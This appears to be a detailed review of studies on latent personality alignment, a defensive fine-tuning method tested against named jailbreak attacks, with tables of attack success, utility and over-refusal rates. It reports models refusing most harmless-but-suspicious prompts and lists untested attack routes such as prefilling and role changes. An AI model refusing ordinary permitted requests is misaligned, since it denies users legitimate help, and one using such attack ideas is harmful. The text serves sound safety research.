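They also published a mixed list of 66 items, which they used for comparison. It comes from the same pool and contains 38 negative items, enough to show what the training data look like:

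| Trait | Negative items in the list | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 15 | I get back at others; I hold a grudge; I contradict others |
| Conscientiousness | 10 | I waste my time; I leave my belongings around; I do not plan ahead |
| Emotional stability | 13 | I often feel blue; I worry about things; I grumble about things |

Only a few of these items, such as "I take advantage of others" and "I cut others to pieces", describe treating other people badly. Most are about untidiness, low mood or a short temper. None of the listed conscientiousness items is about breaking laws.

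Every training example opens with the same system prompt, which introduces statements about "typical thoughts, feelings, and behaviors" and asks the model whether it agrees with each one as a description of itself "as you are now". The prompt adds that there are no right or wrong answers and that the first instinct is usually best, and its last sentence permits the model to decline. IPIP's sample questionnaire also asks people to describe themselves as they are now, but it uses a five-step rating, asks them to compare themselves with others of the same sex and age, and does not mention declining. The borrowed wording fits the training oddly because it asks for honesty, while the training rewards one answer whatever the model is like.

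Using only negative items also departs from normal questionnaire design. IPIP recommends alternating positive and negative items, because respondents who see only one kind may stop reading and give the same answer throughout. It does not treat alternation as essential, and a human scale can work without it. The problem is worse for a model in training, because one fixed reply is correct for all 66 items. The model could get a perfect training score by learning to reject bad descriptions of itself, or by learning to write "I do not agree with this statement" whenever this system prompt appears.

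The earlier study by Le and colleagues, including Merzouk, used mostly positive items. It also had 66 statements, so the two data sets are easy to confuse.

| | Le and colleagues, May 2026 | Merzouk and colleagues, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements to agree with | 45, on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability | none |
| Statements to reject | 21, on sycophancy, hallucination and malice | 66, on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability |
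| Starting models | Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B | Qwen3-8B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B |
| Training steps | 11 to 18 | about 30 on Qwen3-8B, 8 on Mistral |

A model can't get every answer right on the mixed data set by always giving the same one, but this data set is less purely psychometric. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) are familiar faults of language models and have no scale in the Big Five. Malice is close to the behaviour that safety training is meant to prevent. So good results from this data set would not show that ordinary personality items were responsible.

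### One item through a training step

The example below uses the item "I take advantage of others" to show how the parts work together. The probabilities are invented, and the losses are calculated with the LAT formulas above, without the term for harmless requests.

1. The training program places the system prompt before the item. The starting model already tends to reject such statements, so it gives "I do not agree" a probability of 0.95 and "I agree" a probability of 0.04.
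2. The program adds a disturbance at five places in the network: the embedding layer, which turns text into numbers, and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.
3. It improves the disturbance 16 times. Each time it computes the gradient, moves the disturbance a little in the direction that makes "I agree" more likely, and shortens it if it has grown longer than the radius of 6. A disturbance of (6, 8), for example, has length 10, so the program would scale it down to (3.6, 4.8), which has length 6.
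4. With the finished disturbance in place, the program updates the model four times to make "I do not agree" likely again.
5. It discards the disturbance. The next step starts a new search against the changed model.

| | "I do not agree" | "I agree" | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disturbance | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| With the disturbance | 0.10 | 0.85 | 4.20 |
| After four updates, same disturbance | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.87 |

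The first row shows why LPA needs an adversary. A model that already rejects the item has a loss close to zero, so ordinary fine-tuning would hardly change it. The disturbance raises the loss to 4.20, which the outer step can then reduce. LPA thus trains the model to keep an answer it may have given from the beginning, despite the disturbance.

The two fixed answers also diverge at the second word, where "I" is followed by either "do" or "agree". Once the model has written that word, the rest of the sentence is almost certain, so nearly all of the training signal comes from one choice between two words, repeated for 66 items. Thirty such steps improve the disturbance 480 times and update the model 120 times.

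### The adapter that changes

The updates in the fourth step leave the model's original weights alone. They change only an adapter, a small set of added weights, of the kind that *LoRA* (2021) introduced under the name low-rank adaptation. A layer of a language model multiplies its input $x$ by a large table of weights, $W$. *BaLoRA* (2026) gives the calculation with an adapter as

$$\text{output} = Wx + BAx$$

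Training freezes $W$ and changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns. Merzouk and colleagues set $r$, the rank, to 64. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning would change about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 64 has 524,288, or about 3% of that. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first update. After training, developers can add $BA$ to $W$, so the model runs as fast as it did originally.

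The rank limits how the model can change, but probably only slightly here. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, tested adapters of ranks 1 to 512 and found that they do about as well as full fine-tuning in most kinds of post-training. An adapter of rank 64 has far more capacity than it needs to memorise one answer to each of 66 short sentences, so its size can't force the model to learn something general about character.

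*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) has since proposed making LAT more efficient by replacing adversarial training of all the weights with low-rank training. The study covers text classifiers and leaves models that generate free-form answers to later work.

### How much data the method saves

The two LPA papers report very different reductions in data, 75-fold and over 1,000-fold, because only the larger figure includes the harmless prompts in LAT's training data.

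| What is counted | LAT examples | LPA examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merzouk and colleagues, harmful prompts only | 4,947 | 66 | 75 |
| Merzouk and colleagues, all prompts | 170,244 | 66 | 2,579 |
| Le and colleagues, all prompts | 154,500 | 66 | 2,341 |

The ratio of 75 is the fairer measure of how much safety data the items replace, since the harmless prompts serve only to keep the model useful. But the ratio depends on which method LPA is compared with. Le and colleagues also compared it with continuous adversarial training, which perturbs only the embeddings and used 500 harmful examples, less than eight times LPA's 66 items.

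LPA reduces training time by much less than it reduces the number of examples. Le and colleagues report training times of 5 to 10 minutes for LPA, 45 to 90 minutes for LAT (about nine times as long), and 5 to 11 hours for continuous adversarial training. Each LPA step still includes 16 rounds of attack, however few items there are. The main practical gain is that developers don't have to collect and label harmful requests, which matters most to those with small budgets.

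LPA needs no harmless prompts because it drops the $L_{\text{benign}}$ term. Nothing in the training then directly protects the model's other abilities, so stopping early is important. Le and colleagues trained many versions with different data, system prompts and numbers of steps. They discarded those that got stuck repeating themselves in two or more of 100 test answers. From the rest, they chose the version with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) that had lost no more than 2% on MMLU. For a more robust variant, they allowed a loss of up to 15%.

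This procedure weakens the claim that the method uses no harmful data. The researchers did not update the weights on harmful requests, but they used such requests to choose which set of weights to keep. Someone without harmful requests would not know which version to choose. The training text for the more robust variant of Llama 2 also mentioned harm, because that variant used a different system prompt, a general one inherited from LAT, with instructions to avoid "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content".

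Merzouk and colleagues reduced the problem by tuning their settings on Qwen3-8B and reusing them on Llama 3 and Mistral. They say they did not adjust the number of steps for Mistral, but they report results after 8 steps for Mistral and after 30 for Qwen3-8B.

### Which layers, and how large a disturbance

Sheshadri and colleagues found LAT hard to configure, and its results depended on the data, the layers and the size of the disturbance. Merzouk and colleagues therefore tested whether LPA works only with one particular combination of these settings.

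The researchers first disturbed a single layer at a time. The attack success rate (ASR) fell most when they disturbed a layer from 8 to 16, in the middle of the network, and much less when they disturbed the embedding layer or the final layers. Disturbing all five places at once reached a given ASR in fewer steps than disturbing any single layer, so they kept that arrangement.

Merzouk and colleagues think the middle layers matter because they represent abstract ideas such as personality. Early layers deal more with the wording, and late layers with the choice of the next word. The result fits this explanation, but it fits others equally well. If LPA worked by strengthening refusal, or a general tendency to say no, the middle layers might be the best place to attack for the same reason. The cause may also be mechanical, since a disturbance near the end of the network passes through few further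 layers, and training therefore has less opportunity to change how the model processes it.

The size of the disturbance mattered less than its position. ASR fell steadily as the radius grew, but most of the improvement came by a radius of 1, so small errors in the chosen value of 6 should make little difference to ASR on Qwen3-8B. The argument for using 6 on other models rests on the same result, but it is weaker because the typical length of activations differs between layers and between models. A radius of 6 allows a change of one tenth when the typical length is 60, but a disturbance twice as large as the activations themselves when it is 3.

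A single radius also limits the disturbance equally in all directions of activation space, although activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In a side experiment on making Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books, Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the disturbance to match this variation and added a rank-64 adapter. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. Merzouk and colleagues report the radius's effect only on ASR, so a smaller or rescaled disturbance might achieve nearly the same safety with less loss of usefulness.

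## Robustness and usefulness after latent personality alignment

Latent personality alignment (LPA) lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) on all four models its developers tested, but the effect varied widely. It cut the rate by about nine tenths on Llama 3 8B and by only about a sixth on Llama 2 7B.

Both LPA studies ran the same six HarmBench tests, one using direct requests and five using different kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks were GCG, PAIR, TAP, AutoPrompt and AutoDAN. AutoPrompt searches for effective text much as GCG does, and AutoDAN works from jailbreak templates.

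### Attack success on Llama 3 and Llama 2

Le and colleagues compared each starting model with a version trained with LPA and one trained with latent adversarial training (LAT) on harmful requests. The figures are attack success rates, so lower is safer.

| Attack | Llama 3, start | Llama 3, LPA | Llama 3, LAT | Llama 2, start | Llama 2, LPA | Llama 2, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
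| GCG | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| AutoDAN | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| PAIR | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| TAP | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Training Llama 3 on 66 statements with LPA worked almost as well as training it on thousands of harmful requests with LAT, except that the LPA model still answered 5% of direct harmful requests and the LAT model answered none.

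Each of the gains on Llama 2 is small enough to be due to chance. If the test used all 400 of HarmBench's text behaviours, and the two GCG results are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference between 0.40 and 0.34 is about 7 percentage points. But all five jailbreak figures moved in the same direction, so there is probably some real effect.

It is unclear why Llama 2 responded so weakly. Le and colleagues trained it for 15 steps instead of 11 and did not use the questionnaire instructions they gave Llama 3 as its system prompt, so the two experiments differed in more than the model. Their more robust variant, whose system prompt mentioned harm, lowered the average ASR to 0.08, but its score on harmless prompts fell from 0.78 to 0.60. The later study by Merzouk and colleagues did not include Llama 2.

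Training on harmful requests does not guarantee a better result either. On Llama 2, continuous adversarial training raised the average ASR from 0.17 to 0.19 and PAIR's success rate from 0.15 to 0.37.

### Harmful requests outside HarmBench

Le and colleagues chose their final models partly for low attack success rates. Picking the lowest of many noisy results tends to make a model look safer than it would on new requests, so tests outside HarmBench are a useful check. On other sets of harmful requests, the share that Llama 3 mishandled fell from 6.9% to 2.6% on average. It fell from 9.9% to 4.4% on Do-Not-Answer, from 7.0% to 2.7% on HEx-PHI, from 3.3% to 1.0% on StrongREJECT, and from 3.0% to zero on JailbreakBench.

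The improvement therefore isn't limited to HarmBench. Le and colleagues also conclude that personality training generalises better than training on specific harms. Their comparison doesn't support this, because it gives rates only for the starting model and LPA, so LAT might have done as well or better on the same requests. The starting model also handled most of these requests correctly, which left little room for improvement.

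### What the Llama models lost

The abilities of the same models are shown below. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Llama 3, start | Llama 3, LPA | Llama 3, LAT | Llama 2, start | Llama 2, LPA | Llama 2, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| MMLU | 0.630 | 0.614 | 0.613 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0.438 |
| GSM8K | 0.754 | 0.737 | 0.458 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.077 |
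| TruthfulQA (one correct option) | 0.370 | 0.381 | 0.332 | 0.307 | 0.315 | 0.286 |
| MT-Bench | 0.794 | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.189 |

Le and colleagues write that LPA preserves performance, with a "worst-case 0.9% degradation", but their results contradict this. On Llama 3, MMLU fell by 1.6 points, or 2.5% of its starting value, and GSM8K by 1.7 points. MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell by 6 points, or 7.6%, a bigger loss than under LAT. The 0.9% may refer to the harmless prompts alone. Le and colleagues report that earlier methods degraded utility by 8% to 87%, which matches how far the scores of 0.92 and 0.13 on those prompts fall short of the maximum of 1. By the same measure, LPA's 0.99 on Llama 3 would be a loss of about 1%.

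MMLU is also a poor indicator of lost ability. The more robust variant of Llama 3 was trained with the same data and system prompt as the standard one, but for seven more steps. Those steps cut the ASR on direct requests from 0.05 to 0.01 but also lowered the MT-Bench score from 0.734 to 0.467. The MMLU score fell only from 0.614 to 0.607. Le and colleagues used MMLU to decide how much loss of ability was acceptable, so their selection rule could pass a model that had become much worse at conversation.

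The near-perfect score on harmless prompts calls for similar caution, because the same LPA model refused 97.3% of the requests in OR-Bench's hard subset, which look alarming but are harmless.

### Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B

The strongest result comes from Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study by Merzouk and colleagues. They repeated the training eight times, so this result depends less on one lucky run. After 30 steps, ASR was at or near zero on direct requests and all five jailbreaks. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA stayed close to those of the starting model. Merzouk and colleagues report no loss on standard benchmarks in the abstract, but "minimal decreases" in the results section.

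On Llama 3, the same study found that LPA greatly reduced the attack success rate but did not beat LAT on direct requests. Le and colleagues had found the same with a different set of 66 statements.

Mistral 7B is the most informative test because it was the least safe model at the start. Merzouk and colleagues trained it for only eight steps.

| Attack | Starting ASR | ASR after LPA | Reduction |
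|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.79 | 0.33 | 58% |
| GCG | 0.78 | 0.03 | 96% |
| AutoDAN | 0.81 | 0.01 | 99% |
| AutoPrompt | 0.74 | 0.01 | 99% |
| PAIR | 0.73 | 0.25 | 66% |
| TAP | 0.68 | 0.17 | 75% |

Training reduced the attack success rate by 82% on average, but an attacker can choose the most effective method. Before training, that was AutoDAN, which worked 81% of the time. After training, it was asking directly, which worked 33% of the time. The success rate of the best attack therefore fell by 59%, and a model that answers a third of plainly harmful requests is still unsafe.

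LPA worked best against GCG, AutoPrompt and AutoDAN, and less well against requests in ordinary prose. On Mistral, for example, GCG almost never worked after training, while direct requests often still did. This pattern fits poorly with the persona explanation, since a better persona was expected to give little protection against GCG's near-gibberish strings. The adversarial part of the training may have made the model resistant to odd inputs in general, regardless of how it affected the model's character.

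Merzouk and colleagues regard the Mistral figures as a lower limit on what LPA can achieve, since they neither trained for longer nor adjusted the settings. More steps would probably reduce ASR further, but they might also further weaken the model's abilities, which already showed signs of decline after eight steps. The score on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 0.68 to 0.59. MMLU stayed at 0.61, and HellaSwag and SciQ each rose by a point. Winogrande rose from 0.15 to 0.21, but it offers two options per question, so guessing should score about 0.5. Those two figures can't be ordinary accuracies, and they are little help in judging whether the model kept its abilities. The study gives no Mistral results for arithmetic, conversation or over-refusal.

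### How fair the comparison with LAT is

Merzouk and colleagues compared the methods at the most robust point with no detectable loss of utility. This is a reasonable rule for a developer unwilling to lose any performance. It also meant stopping LAT early, although LAT needs many more steps than LPA to lower ASR. The Qwen3-8B results therefore suggest that LPA offers more safety before utility starts to fall. They don't show which method would reach the lower ASR if both ran to completion.

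The rule counts a loss of utility only if the utility tests detect it. The version of Qwen3-8B chosen for LAT refused 99% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, compared with 66% for LPA and 53% for the starting model, yet its utility counted as intact under the rule.

Le and colleagues' LAT version of Llama 2 is also a weak baseline because it had practically stopped working as a chatbot. When Sheshadri and colleagues applied LAT to the same starting model, the resulting model still complied with 96.2% of harmless requests, down from 97.6%. The two teams used different harmless prompts, but that can't explain the collapse on MT-Bench. Something probably went wrong with Le and colleagues' version, so its scores are poor evidence of how much LAT normally reduces a model's usefulness.

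On Llama 3, which gives a fairer comparison, LAT was better on direct requests and conversation, LPA was much better at arithmetic, and the two performed similarly on jailbreaks.

Merzouk and colleagues also argue that LAT had an advantage because its harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, the test benchmark. This is doubtful, because their LAT training used about twelve times as many harmful prompts as HarmBench has text behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues had used a language model to generate their own prompts from examples in AdvBench, an older collection. If Merzouk and colleagues reused that data, LAT also had to generalise to HarmBench, though its training prompts were much closer to the benchmark than personality statements about untidiness and bad moods.

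Figures from different studies are a poor basis for comparing defences. The PAIR attack succeeded against the untrained Llama 3 in 25% of cases in Le and colleagues' tests, but in 8.9% of cases in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, which used different requests and a different judge. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small data sets and inconsistent methods can make it impossible to compare defences fairly.

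### How far to trust the automated judge

No person checked the thousands of answers behind these rates. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found automated judges much less reliable under attack than earlier checks had suggested. They compared human ratings of answers from four open models with the verdicts of four automated judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for direct requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma 27B.

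For these figures, people rated only the answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise, so the figures don't mean that HarmBench misjudges half of all answers. Among the flagged answers, the usual mistake was to call a harmless one harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues had noticed this with a different judge and estimated that, in some cases, most of the "successful" attacks were false alarms.

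False alarms raise ASR, so they can't explain a rate near zero, but they can distort the measured improvement. If half of the flagged answers were harmless both before and after training, Llama 3's true ASR on direct requests would have fallen from 8.5% to 2.5% instead of from 17% to 5%, the same relative reduction. But if the false alarms came mainly from the starting model giving vague or heavily qualified answers that the judge mistook for compliance, replacing those answers with flat refusals would lower the measured ASR without preventing much harm.

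The opposite error, missing harmful answers, would make a model look safer than it is. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that changes in style alone can raise the share of harmful answers a judge misses by up to 24 percentage points. This matters because LPA may change a model's style. But if a judge that normally caught everything began to miss 24% of harmful answers, a true ASR of 20% would appear as about 15%. An error of this size can't explain the results on Qwen3-8B or Llama 3, though it could matter more for small differences between methods.

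Schwinn and colleagues did not test judges on adversarially trained models, whose answers may be unusual in other ways. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest checking some answers with human raters, several judges or both. Human raters would be a better check than several judges, because Schwinn and colleagues found that judges can agree almost unanimously and still be wrong.

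### Attacks and models left untested

Merzouk and colleagues call GCG and AutoPrompt adaptive because both attacks searched for weaknesses in the trained model itself, with full access to its weights, which is a harder test than reusing prompts written for another model. In a stricter sense, though, an adaptive attack is designed around a known defence, and neither study included one. An attacker who knew how LPA works might try situations very unlike a questionnaire, such as assigning the model a character or gradually changing its role over a long conversation.

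The two LPA studies also report no results for prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the opening of the model's answer, or for many-shot jailbreaks. Prefilling was the most successful of Sheshadri and colleagues' six attacks on the untrained Llama 3, and many-shot jailbreaks should work well if the persona account is right. Neither study reports manual attempts to jailbreak the trained models. When Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on their LAT version of Llama 3, it sometimes complied if a dangerous question looked like ordinary curiosity.

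All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none is newer than 2025. Larger models might separate self-description from behaviour more, so training on one would change the other less. They might equally have more coherent personas, which would make the method work better. Merzouk and colleagues leave the question of how LPA scales to later work. Outsiders can't test it on the leading commercial models, because LPA needs access to a model's activations and weights.

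There seem to be no independent replications so far, and the two studies share four authors, so they are not independent either. Merzouk and colleagues have published their code, and training needs only one graphics processor, so a replication on a model of similar size would be inexpensive.

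## Whether the traits cause the safety gain

A fall in the attack success rate (ASR) after latent personality alignment (LPA) does not show that the traits caused it. LPA also teaches the model a fixed reply, exposes its activations to an adversary, and usually starts from a model that already refuses some harmful requests. Any of these could explain part or all of the fall.

On the trait explanation, training favours a more decent persona, which then declines harmful requests. There are at least three rival explanations. LPA might make the model more inclined to refuse in general. Adversarial training on any small set of statements might work equally well, whatever their content. Or LPA might only strengthen refusals that the model learned earlier from harm data. These explanations lead to different predictions:

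| If the gain comes from | Reversing the trained answers | Rejecting neutral statements | Refusals of harmless requests | A model never trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| better traits | raises ASR | has little effect | change little | becomes safer |
| general refusal | lowers ASR if most answers are rejections | lowers ASR | rise sharply | may become safer |
| any small adversarial training set | lowers ASR | lowers ASR | no clear prediction | becomes safer |
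| earlier refusal training | no clear prediction | may lower ASR | may rise | changes little |

More than one explanation may be right. For example, a more decent persona could help the model make better use of refusals it learned from harm data.

### Different items and different answers

Merzouk and colleagues tested how much the items matter by retraining Qwen3-8B on altered data sets.

| Version | Statements | Trained answers |
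|---|---|---|
| Standard LPA | negative items for the three chosen traits | reject all |
| Positive only | positive items for the same traits | accept all |
| Positive and negative | both kinds, either in full or as a subset of 66 | accept positive, reject negative |
| Inverted | both kinds | reject positive, accept negative |
| Shuffled | both kinds | random |
| Irrelevant | items on artistic interests, intellect and sociability | not specified |
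| Full IPIP | all 3,767 IPIP statements | not specified |

At the point where each version answered no more than 5% of direct harmful requests, standard LPA scored at least 19% higher than every other version on Tiny MMLU, a shortened form of MMLU. The inverted, shuffled, irrelevant and full-IPIP versions could also reach a low attack success rate (ASR), but only with a severe loss of utility.

The inverted result is hard to explain by traits. A model that learns to accept "I insult people" and reject "I love to help others" should become more willing to do harm, yet its ASR fell too. The most likely reason is that training damaged the model's general abilities, so it may no longer produce a coherent answer to a harmful request. A model that replied "I agree with this statement" to everything, for example, would have an ASR of zero. Reading a sample of the inverted model's answers would show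 whether this happened.

The comparison holds ASR constant, so it measures how much ability each version loses to reach the same level of safety. Merzouk and colleagues conclude that relevant traits and consistent answers both matter. Their results partly support this, but the gap of at least 19% also separates standard LPA from the correctly labelled mixtures of positive and negative items. Those mixtures have the right traits and answers, so something else about the negative-only data must also matter.

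Le and colleagues reversed the answers in their own data set and retrained Llama 3 8B. They write that this made the model less robust than the starting model on most attacks. The figures for four of the jailbreaks are less clear-cut:

| Attack | Starting model | LPA | LPA with reversed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| AutoDAN | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
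| TAP | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

As with the small gains on Llama 2, differences of up to 5 to 7 percentage points could be due to chance. By that standard, only TAP became clearly more successful than against the starting model. AutoDAN and AutoPrompt hardly changed, and GCG became slightly less successful. PAIR's figure of 0.03 would be a large improvement on the starting model's 0.25, but it is identical to the ordinary LPA result and may be an error. Reversing the answers clearly removed most of LPA's benefit on the other four attacks, but the evidence that it made the model worse than the starting model comes mainly from TAP.

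Even so, this is the best evidence against the idea that any small adversarial training set would protect a model. The reversed version used the same statements and kind of training, but it did not protect the model. The training didn't break the model either, which scored 0.755 on the conversation test MT-Bench, slightly above ordinary LPA's 0.734.

The result also counts against the simplest form of the refusal explanation. In the ordinary version, the model learned to accept 45 statements and reject 21. With the answers reversed, it learned to reject more than twice as many, 45, and accept 21, but it was much less safe.

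The two studies appear to conflict, because reversed answers led to a low ASR in one and not in the other. They may have tested models at different stages of training. Merzouk and colleagues write that the altered versions "can eventually reach low ASR" but lose abilities in the process, whereas Le and colleagues' reversed model could still hold a conversation. If so, the direction of the answers matters while the model still works, and prolonged training lowers ASR whatever the answers are. The studies also used different starting models and statements, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

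### Why rejecting bad traits worked best

Negative items worked better than positive ones, which Merzouk and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that rejecting an undesirable trait directly suppresses the directions in activation space linked to harmful behaviour, while accepting a desirable trait gives a more diffuse signal. They did not test this explanation.

The refusal explanation accounts for the same result more simply. "I do not agree with this statement" resembles declining a request more than "I agree" does, so negative items train the model in something close to refusal. Memorising a single correct reply can't fully explain the advantage, because the positive-only version also had just one.

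The difficulty is that standard LPA and the positive-only version differ in both the statement and the answer:

| | Model learns to reject | Model learns to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Negative items | standard LPA | tested only as part of the inverted version |
| Positive items | tested only as part of the inverted version | positive-only version |

Splitting the inverted version into its two halves would separate these influences. If training a model to reject "I love to help others" lowered ASR as efficiently as training it to reject "I insult people", the act of rejection would explain the safety gain. If it failed to lower ASR or made the model less safe, the content of the statement would matter.

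Le and colleagues' reversed version contained both halves, and its failure suggests that rejection alone is not enough. But some of their statements were about malice, and standard LPA on Qwen3-8B did not use such statements, so the result may not apply there.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Merzouk and colleagues reasoned that if LPA works by making the model refuse more in general, refusals of harmless requests should rise in proportion to the fall in ASR. They tested this on OR-Bench's hard subset. A language model classified each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, which declines the request but offers an alternative. They counted both kinds of refusal as over-refusal.

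Over-refusal rose from 53% to 66% with LPA and to 99% with latent adversarial training (LAT). LPA made the model refuse about 28% of the harmless prompts it would otherwise have answered (13 of 47 percentage points), while LAT made it refuse nearly all of them. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that the 13-point rise is a real drawback and claim only that refusal in general cannot fully explain the fall in ASR.

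Part of the argument is that LAT and LPA had similarly low ASRs but very different rates of over-refusal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because ASR cannot fall below zero. Once a model refuses every harmful request in the test, making it more inclined to refuse raises only over-refusal. LAT may therefore have increased the same tendency to refuse more than LPA did.

The comparison with the starting model is more informative. Suppose a model gives every request a harmfulness score and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful requests follow the same distribution with mean $\mu$. Then

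$$\text{over-refusal} = 1-\Phi(t), \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Phi(t-\mu)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If LPA only amplified refusal, it would lower $t$ and leave $\mu$ unchanged. With an invented starting ASR of 20%, the consequences would be:

| | Harmless requests refused | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53% | 20% |
| Threshold lowered to match LPA's over-refusal | 66% | 12% |
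| Threshold lowered to bring ASR to 1% | 94% | 1% |

On these assumptions, an increase in refusal as small as LPA's could not bring ASR close to zero unless the model also got better at separating harmful from harmless requests. But the calculation depends on how widely the scores vary. If scores for harmful requests varied only 0.3 times as much as those for harmless ones, the same shift to 66% would cut ASR from 20% to 2.5%. The result on Qwen3-8B therefore rules out indiscriminate refusal but not a moderate general increase in refusal.

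Le and colleagues found far more over-refusal. Their LPA model refused 97.3% of the same prompts, compared with 99.6% for LAT. They describe this as better calibration, but LPA still answered only 2.7% of the prompts. They give no figure for the starting model, so their results don't show how much of the over-refusal LPA caused.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap between 66% and 97.3%. Le and colleagues' figures probably come from Llama 3, which may have been more cautious than Qwen3-8B from the start. They also chose their final version for its low ASR, and they limited how much MMLU performance it could lose but not how much it could over-refuse. The scoring and the system prompt used during the test may also have differed. Merzouk and colleagues used only "You are a helpful assistant", and a prompt that explicitly permits refusal would probably produce more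 refusals.

The number of rejections in the training data is a poor explanation for the difference in refusals, because the model that refused more had learned to reject 21 statements, compared with 66 for the other. Merzouk and colleagues also trained a Llama 3 model on IPIP items but report over-refusal only for Qwen3-8B. Testing the Llama 3 model on OR-Bench before and after that training would show whether the difference comes from the model or from the training.

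### Refusal wording and fixed replies

Merzouk and colleagues ended the LPA system prompt with a sentence permitting the model to refuse, because personality questionnaires often let people skip items. When they trained Qwen3-8B without that sentence, its ASR on direct requests was still only 0.04 and its utility remained intact, so the sentence isn't necessary for the effect on this model. The test doesn't address refusals the model had already learned, and the published result doesn't cover jailbreaks or over-refusal.

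Whether the traits caused the safety gain may also be unsettled for Llama 3. In Le and colleagues' study, Llama 3 was trained with the refusal sentence and improved greatly, while the standard version of Llama 2 was trained with a different system prompt and barely improved. The models differ in other ways, so the sentence may be irrelevant, but running the same test on Llama 3 would take few resources.

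The fixed reply is another possible source of refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models, which have had no instruction or safety tuning, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They kept the requests the same but varied the answers to the harmful ones, some of which began with a standard refusal and then gave reasons, while others gave only the reasons. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then complied with harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and with harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from two other tests.

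| Form of the training answers | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (OKTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | 2% | 71% | 60% |
| Standard refusal, then reasons | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Refusal in varied wording, then reasons | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2% | 44% | 46% |

Even a polite opening with no refusal in it made the model turn down many more harmless requests. Kim and Kim think that repeating an opening teaches the model to associate it with superficial features of the request. They also tried adding a refusal sentence only to the answers to requests containing a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless requests about shooting fell from 88% to 72%. Its compliance with harmless requests about money also fell, from 60% to 42%, but its compliance with those about drugs, killing or stealing fell much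 less or not at all.

LPA uses the same short reply for every negative item, so some of its over-refusal may come from that repetition rather than from the model's character. Researchers could test this by varying the wording of the reply or adding a reason, such as "No, because I try to treat people fairly". If over-refusal fell while ASR stayed low, the trait explanation would look stronger, because the safety gain would not depend on a stock phrase.

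### How free of harm the statements are

Merzouk and colleagues call their data harm-agnostic because it doesn't explicitly mention harm, but a few items come close to what HarmBench tests. "I insult people" is close to harassment, and rejecting "I take advantage of others" is a mild form of rejecting fraud. The items about untidiness and low mood have no such connection.

A few statements could account for most of the effect. Every variant that used the chosen traits combined agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, so the results don't separate their effects. If the conscientiousness and emotional-stability items reduced harmful responses on their own, statements about hurting people would be unlikely to explain the gain. If only the agreeableness items did, LPA would look more like a very small and general form of training against harm. Breaking the ASR down by type of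 request would also help, since training on insults should carry over to harassment more easily than to chemical weapons.

Le and colleagues' data include statements about malice, so a model trained on the reversed answers may become easier to attack simply because it learns to accept malicious descriptions of itself. The result would then provide little evidence about the effects of untidiness or low mood.

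### Dependence on earlier refusal training

Mistral 7B is the best available test of whether LPA depends on a model already having a strong tendency to refuse. Cui and colleagues used the same version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, to answer suspicious prompts while building OR-Bench because they considered it a model "without safety moderation". They also found that Mistral models accept most prompts.

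LPA nevertheless lowered Mistral's ASR on direct requests from 79% to 33%. Mistral began to refuse plain requests that it had previously answered, which rules out one form of the claim about earlier training, that LPA only protects existing refusals against jailbreaks.

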